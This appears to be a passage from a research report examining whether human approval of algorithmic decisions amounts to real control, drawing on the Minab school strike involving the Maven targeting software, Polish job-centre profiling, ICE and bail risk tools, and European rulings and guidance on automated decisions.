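Military Times also reports, citing Defense Department data, that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. The figure measures how often Maven recognises objects in images correctly, not whether a site is a lawful target, so it is not enough on its own to work out how many of the thousand nominations should have been refused.

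### The school in Minab

On the war's first day, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but satellite images show that it was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016.

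In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Investigators submitted findings to Centcom in April, according to CNN's reporting in Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not published them by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). AI's role in the strike is therefore not established.

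People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among its recommended targets. They also said that some Centcom staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

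If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven nominated the school. The school might have been targeted even without Maven, because a planner working by hand from the same records would also have seen a naval facility. Former military officials made this argument to the news site Semafor in March, blaming people who had left the data out of date. The counterargument is that a slower process would have given someone more time to notice the error. Both arguments could be right, and only a detailed account of how the target moved through the system could show how much the speed mattered.

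Reviewers' chances of noticing an error depended heavily on what they could see. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them with a tool that was not connected to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. These repeated checks added little to one another because the reviewers apparently did not have the analyst's note. By contrast, the hotline workers in Allegheny could correct bad scores because they could open the accurate records in a few clicks.

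Review time would be a poor guide here. An officer might have studied the target file for an hour and found nothing wrong, but a recent satellite photograph would have shown a playground, and the school had a website. Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

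### Ignored warnings or missing ones

Two accounts of the failure suggest that staff treated the software in almost opposite ways. Three sources told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets had built-in alerts about this. Bloomberg's sources said instead that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. Those staff presumably took the absence of a flag to mean that the information was sound.

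In CNN's account, people dismissed a machine's warnings, as prescribers do with most drug alerts. In Bloomberg's, they missed a problem because the machine had not flagged it, like the participants in Skitka's flight simulator. A log would record the dismissed warnings as overrides and the reliance on Maven as acceptance. Both accounts may be accurate, since different staff could have used different tools.

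Palantir denies responsibility for the error, saying that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. But after the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence and flag mistakes that human reviewers may have missed. These functions could well prevent another error like the one at Minab, but they could also encourage the habit that Bloomberg's sources described, because staff who know that the software checks for stale data have one more reason not to check for it themselves.

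The Minab strike is weak evidence of the overall error rate. One known mistake among 1,000 targets would be an error rate of 0.1%, but people learned of this mistake because the missiles hit a school full of children. A strike on an empty warehouse with an equally outdated label might never be discovered. The UN mission also examined a strike that killed 22 people around a sports complex in Lamerd. Nobody has independently checked the rest of the first day's targets.

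### Warnings in Congress and a change in doctrine

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This fits the evidence from other fields, including Anthropic's test of permission prompts. But the warning is an argument from critics and provides no data on how officers at Centcom behave.

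War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* goes further and argues that Western armies cannot keep their current form of oversight while choosing targets at machine speed. It proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgements humans should keep making. An auditor could then at least check for those judgements. A general promise of a "human in the loop" does not specify which of the six steps the human has to perform.

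The Pentagon appears to be moving the other way. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without a public announcement. The new doctrine describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and envisages a later stage where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. It also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

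If human monitoring comes to mean that a strike goes ahead unless someone objects, the approval rate would be 100% even if the officer were asleep, as the benefits clerk's was during the week she was ill. Records would then have to show that someone was watching and had time to intervene.

### Britain's plans

Britain is building a system called the Digital Targeting Web, which will connect sensors, databases and weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) says one aim is to "act faster than our adversaries", and also promises accuracy and precision. Sir Richard Barrons, a retired general who helped write the government's defence review, told MPs in July that the web would support decisions such as ranking targets and allocating them to weapons.

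A briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes a hypothetical attack in which a Royal Navy ship detects enemy drones approaching a British base on an island and destroys some of them. The ship automatically sends its data to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat from the remaining drones.

A drone attack on a base is one of the easier cases for a quick human decision. Sensors can see the drones approaching, so the deciders may be able to see most of what they need, like the factory worker who hits a stop button. A building on a years-old list is much harder to judge, because everything on the screen may look right while the evidence that would change the decision is in another database. If the ministry timed its deciders only in exercises with incoming drones, it would learn very little about how they would have handled Minab.

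British policy on the human's role is also unsettled. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence has appointed 26 companies to develop software for Asgard, an army programme. It quotes the ministry's requirement for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, a phrase that could describe a full review of the evidence or a single click. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets.

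Britain is still developing these systems, so it could decide in advance what they record. That would be easier than reconstructing decisions after a strike has gone wrong, as the Pentagon's investigators have had to do.

### The records that would settle it

The public evidence about military approvals is mostly testimony about how long they took and leaks about one disastrous error. If the testimony is true, it is fairly strong evidence that some Israeli officers early in the war were not really deciding, because checking the target's sex could not have caught most of the errors they described. The evidence about Centcom is much weaker, because nobody outside it knows how long reviewers spent, what they looked at or how often they refused. The following records would help an investigator reach firmer conclusions.

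| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Every nomination, including those that officers rejected or sent back | The override rate, with a known denominator |
| Times for each step, and which documents and images the reviewer opened | Whether the reviewer could have seen the error |
| Alerts that appeared, and how staff responded | Whether staff dismissed warnings or never received them |
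| An independent assessment of a random sample of nominations | How often the software was wrong, and how often reviewers caught it |
| What happened after an officer objected | Whether an objection could stop a strike |

A sample of a few hundred names could be large enough. If auditors examined 400 random names from a list like Lavender's and found 40 errors, the true error rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%. If officers had stopped only two of those 40, they would very likely be catching less than 20% of all errors. The sample would have to include nominations that officers refused, because leaving those out would hide every error they caught.

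The difficult part would be establishing whether a target was correct. Auditors can usually find out whether a building was a school, but they may never be certain whether a dead man belonged to an armed group. In such cases, analysts who haven't seen the software's score could judge whether the evidence available at the time justified the nomination. Armies could also plant wrong targets in exercises, where an officer's failure to spot one harms nobody.

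Much of this material would have to stay secret, but secrecy doesn't prevent an audit, as GAO's report on the TSA's X-ray tests shows.

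## Human control exercised before the approval step

Before an intelligence officer checks a target, other people have already entered the data and chosen the criteria, as commanders did for the targeting system Lavender. On the upstream view, these earlier choices determine most outcomes, so override and approval rates don't measure the control people exert through them. Polish job centres are a good test of this view because researchers obtained the scoring rules and override figures and interviewed staff.

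### How Poland sorted the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". Profile I was for people who could probably find work with little help. Profile II gave access to the widest range of training and subsidised work. People in profile III, about a third of the total, lost access to most programmes.

The profile depended on 24 questions. The software answered eight from existing records, such as the person's age, sex and time out of work. A clerk interviewed the person and ticked answers to the other 16. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, answers earned from 0 to 8 points, and more points meant worse job prospects. The software added up the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work, and multiplied the totals by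 fixed weights. It then compared the results with fixed boundaries and proposed a profile, which the clerk could accept or change.

Clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the scheme's abolition. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* gives the labour ministry's figure as 0.58%. Almost half of the clerks had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to but rarely did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, drawing on later research, say only that the rate was below 4%.

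AlgorithmWatch gives two reasons: clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The software made both problems worse by requiring a typed justification for each change to a profile and displaying a reminder that every change was recorded. In 2014, each clerk was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. That December, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to answer.

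The clerks' acceptances are poor evidence that they agreed with the tool. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *How context matters* (2025), another study of the Polish scheme, warns against blaming low override rates only on human cognitive limits. It finds that policy, workplace organisation, professional standards and technology also affected how well staff could oversee the tool.

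### Choosing the answers

The ministry advised clerks to hide the questionnaire from unemployed people because it expected them to lie if they knew the available answers. Clerks therefore asked open questions and ticked options that the person never saw. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed staff and unemployed people and found that this gave clerks a lot of influence over the score.

One question, about what made it hard for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. For a homeless person, one clerk ticked "too much competition" if she thought the only obstacle was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if the person was dirty. Another clerk looked for a listed problem, such as poor health, that might be connected with the homelessness.

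Other people gave conditional answers. If someone would commute three hours a day, but only for good pay, the clerk had to decide whether to count them as ready to commute. Clerks could also skip a question when they thought they already knew the answer. For example, they might infer from a record of rejected job offers that someone did not want to work, although the person could have had good reasons for turning the jobs down.

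Any of these choices could move someone into a different profile. The log would then show a clerk accepting the software's result, even though she had chosen the answers that produced it.

Picking the nearest available answer is interpretation and need not be an attempt to control the result. There is less evidence of deliberate steering. At one job centre, staff made sure that homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score, but they may have done this by openly changing the profile, which would count as an override. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) provides better evidence, reporting that staff worked around the system invisibly, "without overtly correcting it". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur say more specifically that caseworkers sometimes used the data they entered to influence the result.

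Some clerks changed the system's inputs to get a different result, but nobody has established how often. Suppose a clerk profiles 1,000 people, openly changes six results and alters another 54 through the answers she chooses to enter. She has changed the outcome for 60 people, but her override rate is only 0.6% because it counts just the six open changes. An auditor could look for the hidden changes by checking whether unusually many scores fell just to one side of a boundary.

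Pretrial officers in the United States can also influence a bail decision before it reaches the judge, because they often calculate the defendant's risk score and write a report. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in this work and visited eight jurisdictions. One officer described returning to the answers on employment and drug use when a defendant was close to the line for release: "I will go back and play with it". Changing the answers usually didn't change the recommendation. When it did, the officer sometimes gave the defendant the better result.

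Even officers who are not trying to affect the result can produce different scores from the same facts. Two officers at one agency in Virginia disagreed about what counted as having a job. One required 20 hours of work a week, while the other required 30 and excluded odd jobs. A defendant who worked 25 hours would count as employed or unemployed depending on who interviewed him.

Virginia's officers can also override the recommendation openly if they give the court written reasons. State guidelines limit overrides to 15% of cases, so an override rate below 15% may reflect the limit more than the officers' opinion of the tool. They can get around the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and describing "mitigating/aggravating circumstances" in the report.

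Officers make some of these overrides more to avoid blame than to reduce risk. One officer recommended against bond for people charged with rape because of what might happen if the agency had supported releasing someone who then attacked again. "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me," the officer told Riley.

Bail judges' override rates are harder to interpret when an officer can change the tool's recommendation before the judge sees it. Suppose the tool recommends release, the officer changes the recommendation to detention, and the judge detains the defendant. The judge has followed the report in front of her, but an analyst who sees only the tool's output and her decision would count the officer's override as hers.

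Override rates leave out cases that were never scored. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial staff suspected that guards who didn't want to arrange one sometimes reported that the defendant had declined. Those defendants have no score, and a judge may hold that against them.

Riley's interviews are good evidence that these practices exist, but not of how common they are. Some officers thought nobody should override the tool. Kentucky has removed one opportunity for discretion by calculating scores in state-run call centres without an interview, although its officers still write reports that can influence the judge.

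### Changes before the final application

People can also exert control before a recorded approval in processes that involve no software. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may conduct national security surveillance. Its published approval rate was over 99%, and critics called the court a rubber stamp.

Reggie Walton, then presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, wrote to Senator Patrick Leahy in July 2013 that the court's approval statistics covered only final applications. The government altered many applications before that stage and withheld others, often after learning that a judge would probably refuse. In a second letter that October, Walton reported that 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months had been changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions.

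If that quarter was typical, the court intervened in about one matter in four while approving nearly everything that reached a final decision. These interventions are strong evidence that someone read the applications, despite the high approval rate. They are weaker evidence that the court stopped unjustified surveillance, because the court decided which changes were substantive. A judge might narrow an order to protect someone's privacy, or ask for a missing fact and then approve exactly what the government wanted. Withheld applications are also ambiguous, since the government might drop a bad request or learn to phrase it better.

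Utah's warrant records include some of this exchange, because they show first-attempt approvals separately from eventual ones. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, so they may also exert much of their control before the final approval. In both cases, an analyst needs the earlier versions to see what the reviewer changed.

### Writing the result into the rules

Polish clerks and American pretrial officers influenced individual scores, but Polish officials decided in advance roughly how many people should get each profile. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, the ministry adjusted the formula to put 20% of unemployed people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. In 2015 it quietly changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. It estimated that the new formula would affect the classification of hundreds of thousands of people, more than 10%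 of the unemployed, which is about 17 times the share of profiles that clerks openly changed.

The officials had started work on the algorithm in 2012 and had a first version by January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law it was supposed to apply. The law required job centres to offer help appropriate to each person's needs but did not say how many points any answer should earn. A team of ministry officials and job-centre staff decided the points in discussions, and a statistician later adjusted the formula to produce the target shares. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, criticise the ministry for fitting the formula to assumptions it had already made instead of to the results of its analysis.

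This was political control over who received scarce help. Before the reform, about 90% of unemployed people belonged to groups with priority for assistance, but there was far too little money to help them all. Some members of the design team told researchers that the algorithm let them get around legal obligations they considered bad but could not persuade politicians to change.

Choosing the rules gave officials a great deal of influence over the results, but not complete control. Official statistics cited by AlgorithmWatch put only 2–5% of people in profile I and around 30% in profile III, which doesn't match either set of targets. The sample used to adjust the formula may have been unrepresentative, or clerks may have ticked different answers once real help depended on those answers.

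Immigration detention in the United States shows more directly how changing the rules affects an override rate. Since 2012, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a tool that rates the danger someone poses and their risk of absconding. It originally recommended detention or release, or referred the case to a supervisor. Obama administration officials hoped it would nudge officers towards detaining fewer people.

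Many officers disagreed with the tool. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) examined 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when the agency used 19 versions of the tool, and found that officials repeatedly edited it to reduce disagreement. Vice reports that a Department of Homeland Security review put the override rate at nearly 22% in the first year and 7.6% after changes to the algorithm in 2014.

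According to Koulish and Calvo, the agency had moved the tool's recommendations closer to what officers already wanted, so the falling override rate was partly a sign of the officers' influence. Someone who saw only those two percentages might conclude instead that officers had become more deferential.

Edits to the algorithm don't explain all of the change in how often officers disagreed with it. Disagreement with one version rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, although that version stayed the same. In late September, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Officers had disagreed with about 26% of low-risk safety ratings over a 44-day period, but they disagreed with 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the day after that. Koulish and Calvo attribute this to politics. As with the bail judges who became stricter after a violent case, the increase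 wasn't evidence that officers were reviewing cases more carefully.

### When "release" disappeared

In June 2017, ICE stopped its risk assessment tool from ever recommending release. The agency said it wanted to match a new executive order on immigration, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). A court declaration from the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) indicates that ICE had already removed bond recommendations in about February 2015.

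Hausman (2025) compared decisions before and after the June 2017 change in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases, and officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone.

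A simplified example, which leaves out cases that the tool refers to a supervisor, shows how such a change affects an override rate. An officer reads 100 files with equal care. The old tool recommends releasing ten people, and she releases four of those ten and detains everyone else. The new tool recommends detaining all 100.

| | Tool recommends release | Officer releases | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
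| Old tool | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| New tool, same decisions | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| New tool, half as many releases | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Her override rate falls from 6% to 4% even if she reads the same files and makes the same decisions. A more lenient officer, who had released nine of the ten, would see her rate rise from 1% to 9% without becoming any more independent. The bottom row is closest to what Hausman found. Releases halve, and the officer agrees with the tool 98% of the time. A manager might cite that agreement as evidence of better recommendations.

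The drop in releases was sudden, so a gradual shift in officers' attitudes can't easily explain it. But ICE changed several things on the same day. It altered the flight-risk ratings, and the tool began referring cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. Hausman could not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the missing recommendation. The cut in referrals also matters in itself, because each referral required a supervisor to decide a case without a recommendation from the tool.

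Staff could still override the tool, as an ICE spokesman noted (Above the Law, 2018), but in the New York office they did so less than 1% of the time after the change (The Intercept, 2020). A lawsuit over the office's practices alleged that the share of low-risk detainees it released had fallen from about 47% to 3%, according to Gizmodo.

### Controlling a policy and deciding a case

The upstream view is therefore right that approval-step rates miss a lot of human control. A defender of these systems might go further and argue that if people chose the rules, they decided the cases. The main objection is that someone can control a rule without ever considering the person it affects, as with the manager who set the benefits office's income limit.

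Someone controls a policy if choosing differently would change how the system treats a whole group of people. Someone decides a case if the facts about one person could change what she does, and her action could then change that person's outcome. The Polish officials who set the target shares controlled the policy but decided nobody's case, because they knew nothing about the individuals whose profiles would change. The clerk who had to describe a homeless man using an inadequate list of answers had no control over the list, but she may well have decided his case.

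The person at the approval step may control neither the policy nor the individual case. An officer who accepts every recommendation to detain, whatever the file contains, has no control over ICE's policy and does not decide any cases. By contrast, a surveillance-court judge who makes the government narrow an application has influenced an individual case before the stage that the published statistics cover. Evidence of activity before the approval step therefore supports the claim that a person decided a case only if it shows someone responding to the facts of that case.

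Individual consideration isn't always necessary. A pension office can apply a minimum age without having a clerk consider each case, and most people would accept that the legislature had made the decision. The objection to skipping individual consideration is stronger when the law provides for it. Polish law provided for help suited to each person's needs. In New York, the claimants' lawyers argued that ICE must make individual assessments and "cannot outsource" them to an algorithm, as quoted in ACLU's *NYCLU Lawsuit*.

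According to The Daily Beast's *Is ICE’s ‘Risk Tool’ Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?*, the judge in that case said that releases had become so rare that the programme was fundamentally different, and that it made no difference whether the tool, the arresting officers or their supervisors were responsible. Near-uniform results are also some evidence about individual cases. If almost everyone is detained, including people rated low-risk, facts about the person are making very little difference to the outcome. Officers might study every file and reach the same answer each time, but that becomes harder to believe as the files become more varied.

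A 2022 settlement required ICE to make individual custody decisions. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the claimants' lawyers alleged in March 2025 that ICE's New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. If they are right, the settlement did not ensure that the office made individual decisions.

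A Polish clerk could choose answers to help someone whom the questionnaire described badly, but she could just as easily choose them out of prejudice. Unemployed people could not see which answers the clerk had chosen or appeal against the profile, and some of those whom Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed did not know that a clerk had profiled them.

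## What courts and regulators accept as proof of human involvement

A person refused a loan or dismissed by an app may have different legal rights depending on whether a human made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Organisations may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent, and the person can then usually ask for a human to intervene.

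Article 22's protection does not apply if a human was already meaningfully involved in the decision, so a lender could try to escape the rule by paying someone to approve decisions without reviewing them. European data-protection authorities state in their guidance that a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and that any oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper from the Dutch authority, quotes this guidance at length.

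The guidance matters because the wording of Article 22 could support a weaker test. Baum and Laux point out that many people read the article as requiring a human "in the loop", without whom no decision can be made. A benefits clerk who signs every refusal unread would meet that requirement. She would fail the token-gesture test, but somebody would have to prove it, and the guidance doesn't specify how many approvals or how short a review time would be enough proof.

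### Uber's risk team

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether software alone had dismissed four Uber drivers, whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's output.

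De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that Uber described a specialised team that investigated each fraud signal, and a rule that two employees had to agree before deactivating an account. The lower court relied on this description of the procedure when it found that there was meaningful human intervention.

The appeal judges asked what the employees had done. For three of the drivers, Uber could not explain how its staff had influenced the decision, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or asked for their side of the story. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, adds that the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The judges concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act",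 as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, and treated the three dismissals as solely automated.

The judges reached the opposite conclusion about the fourth driver because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which nobody disputed. They thought the interview made real human involvement plausible enough. An interview is better evidence than a signature because it lets the reviewer learn information that the software doesn't have. But it doesn't show that anything the driver said could have changed the result.

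Figures on the team's other decisions might have helped Uber show that its staff did not confirm every accusation, for example if the team had cleared 200 of every 1,000 drivers the software flagged. But the judges would still not have known whether anyone considered the facts about these three drivers. Uber held the records and lost on this point because it produced so little from them. A company that keeps only the final approval could therefore lose a similar case even if its staff had read every file.

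In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824.99 million over automated deactivations. According to the French regulator CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), the case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, and when it blocked them temporarily or permanently for low ratings.

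*Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, from The Next Web, reports that Uber will appeal. *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*, from Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports the company's claims that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never made them permanent without human review, and that it never automated any permanent deactivation. The two sides disagree about the permanent deactivations for low ratings. On the temporary fraud suspensions, they may disagree only about which decision counts. If software blocks a driver on Monday and an employee reviews the case on Thursday, software decided that he could not work for those three days, even if the employee decided whether he could come back.

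### A credit score that others rely on

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered a case in which one company ran the software and another had the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

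The judges ruled that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. The Dutch government explains in a letter published by the upper house of parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2025) that Article 22 applies when the outcome depends mainly on an automated score, even if a human makes the final decision.

The evidence of heavy reliance came from the German court that referred the case. It had found that the bank almost always refused the loan when an applicant's score was too low. The EU judges accepted this finding and did not investigate the bank's procedures themselves.

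This finding resembles an approval rate, but it covers only applicants with low scores. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores and lends to 60 of 100 with high scores. Its decisions match the scores for 95% of the applicants with low scores, who are the people the score may have harmed. The overall rate is lower, at 155 of 200 or 77.5%, and might suggest that the bank's loan officers think for themselves. The German court looked at the relevant group, and the benefits office in the first example would do the same if it counted only recommendations to refuse.

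The pattern still doesn't fully prove that loan officers rely on the score. Officers who examined every application closely might find their own reasons to refuse nearly everyone with a low score. That seems unlikely when the bank has paid for the score to avoid this work, but an investigator could check by comparing applicants just above and below the bank's cut-off, as researchers did with bail recommendations.

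The judges also had a practical reason for their ruling. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank but not from SCHUFA, and the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling therefore extends responsibility to an organisation that acts before the approval step, which is consistent with the upstream view.

In the Uber case, the Amsterdam judges looked for signs that someone had considered each driver, while in SCHUFA the EU judges relied on how consistently a low score led to a refusal. Neither ruling depended on how long a reviewer had spent.

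### What regulators ask organisations to measure

The Dutch authority's consultation paper of March 2025 discusses all the measures in more detail than either court did. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, but only as a starting point for further investigation. It also suggests giving reviewers feedback on how accurately they handle that output, and tracking the number of complaints and objections from the people affected. Complaints are easy to count, but many people with a good case will never complain.

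The Dutch authority says that less review time makes an intervention less meaningful but that "there is no ideal time unit". It recommends testing the process with reviewers before introducing an algorithm, partly to find out how long they need, and notes that such trials may require invented data. An organisation could use the results as a baseline. If trained clerks needed four minutes for a typical claim in the trial and spend 45 seconds on similar claims a year later, a manager should find out why, even though no law sets a minimum.

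The Dutch authority recommends planted errors too, under the name "mystery shopping". It also proposes having reviewers make some decisions before they see the algorithm's output, or without the algorithm, and then comparing the two sets of answers.

It also suggests mixing randomly chosen people into the queue of cases that the algorithm selected, which could show whether reviewers judge each case on its facts. Suppose fraud investigators don't know which cases are random, and they confirm fraud in 80% of the cases the software selected. If they also confirm it in 75% of the random cases, they are probably finding fraud by habit. If they confirm it in 2% of the random cases, they are evidently responding to the facts. The disadvantage is that the agency has to investigate people it has no reason to suspect.

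The Dutch authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* says it calls for manageable workloads and continuous monitoring, including of override rates. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organisations asked during the consultation whether the guidance would be binding. The authority's press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes the document as practical help and education. A company that ignores the suggested tests is therefore not automatically breaking the law, but it may struggle to answer questions like those Uber faced.

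The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses the VioGén police system as an example and explicitly avoids interpreting the law. It recommends enough time for review, and lists auditing, sampling and feedback from affected people as practical ways to improve oversight.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and organisations have to consider how far profiling determined the result. In guidance on AI that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, asks organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and why. It warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The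 regulator thus treats a high approval rate as a reason to ask for evidence of real assessment.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. Neither article mentions override rates, review times or planted errors.

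The EU postponed these duties shortly before they were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that safety laws already regulate.

| Source | Override rate | Review time | Testing reviewers |
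|---|---|---|---|
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consultation, March 2025 | Named as a starting point | Enough time, with no fixed minimum | Planted errors, and decisions without the algorithm |
| Final Dutch guidance, July 2025, as summarised by Digital Policy Alert | Named | Manageable workloads | Continuous monitoring |
| EDPS, September 2025 | Cites a 95% agreement rate as an example | Sufficient time | Auditing and sampling |
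| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Adding a person to a high-risk system is an obvious way to try to get around the rules. Bauer reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for consultation until June 2026, would keep the system in the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn its output.

Bauer argues that a regulator can't easily check whether a reviewer is able to catch errors. The regulator can see that the company assigned and trained someone, but this is weak evidence of that ability. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, expects that until late 2027 contracts will settle whether human oversight is real, if anything does. This seems too pessimistic. Article 22 already applies, as Uber's fine shows, and a regulator could learn a good deal about reviewers' abilities by asking for the results of planted-error tests.

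### Banks and health insurers in the United States

American bank supervisors, by contrast, have treated each override as a sign that the model was not working as intended or had limitations. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, took this view in 2011 guidance on the statistical models that banks use, for example to decide who gets a loan. They told banks to analyse the reasons for overrides, and warned that the model often needed revision if the override rate was high or if overrides consistently improved the results.

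The supervisors were asking about the quality of the model, while Article 22 is about who made the decision. A bank could follow the supervisors' advice and end up with weaker-looking evidence of human involvement. Suppose its loan officers override 15% of a model's recommendations, mostly because the model underestimates self-employed applicants' income. The bank corrects the model, and the override rate falls to 3%, although the officers are reading the files as carefully as before.

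The bank could protect itself by keeping a record of the reasons for the old overrides and of how it changed the model. This record would show that the officers' objections had influenced later decisions, which is fairly strong evidence of human control over the policy, but it would not show that anyone had considered a particular customer.

Several states require a qualified person to review a case before a health insurer can refuse care as medically unnecessary. In Arizona, since July 2026, a medical director must review each case individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician, rather than an AI tool, to make these decisions after considering the patient's own medical history and circumstances.

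These laws regulate what the clinician does, so they apply even if the software is always right. Signing a batch of refusals without opening any files, as former Cigna employees described, would clearly not count as an individual review. But the laws do not set a minimum number of minutes or refusals. An insurer could point to the records the doctor opened and the reasons she wrote, and a patient's lawyer could use the minimum-time test to show that she had not read the records.

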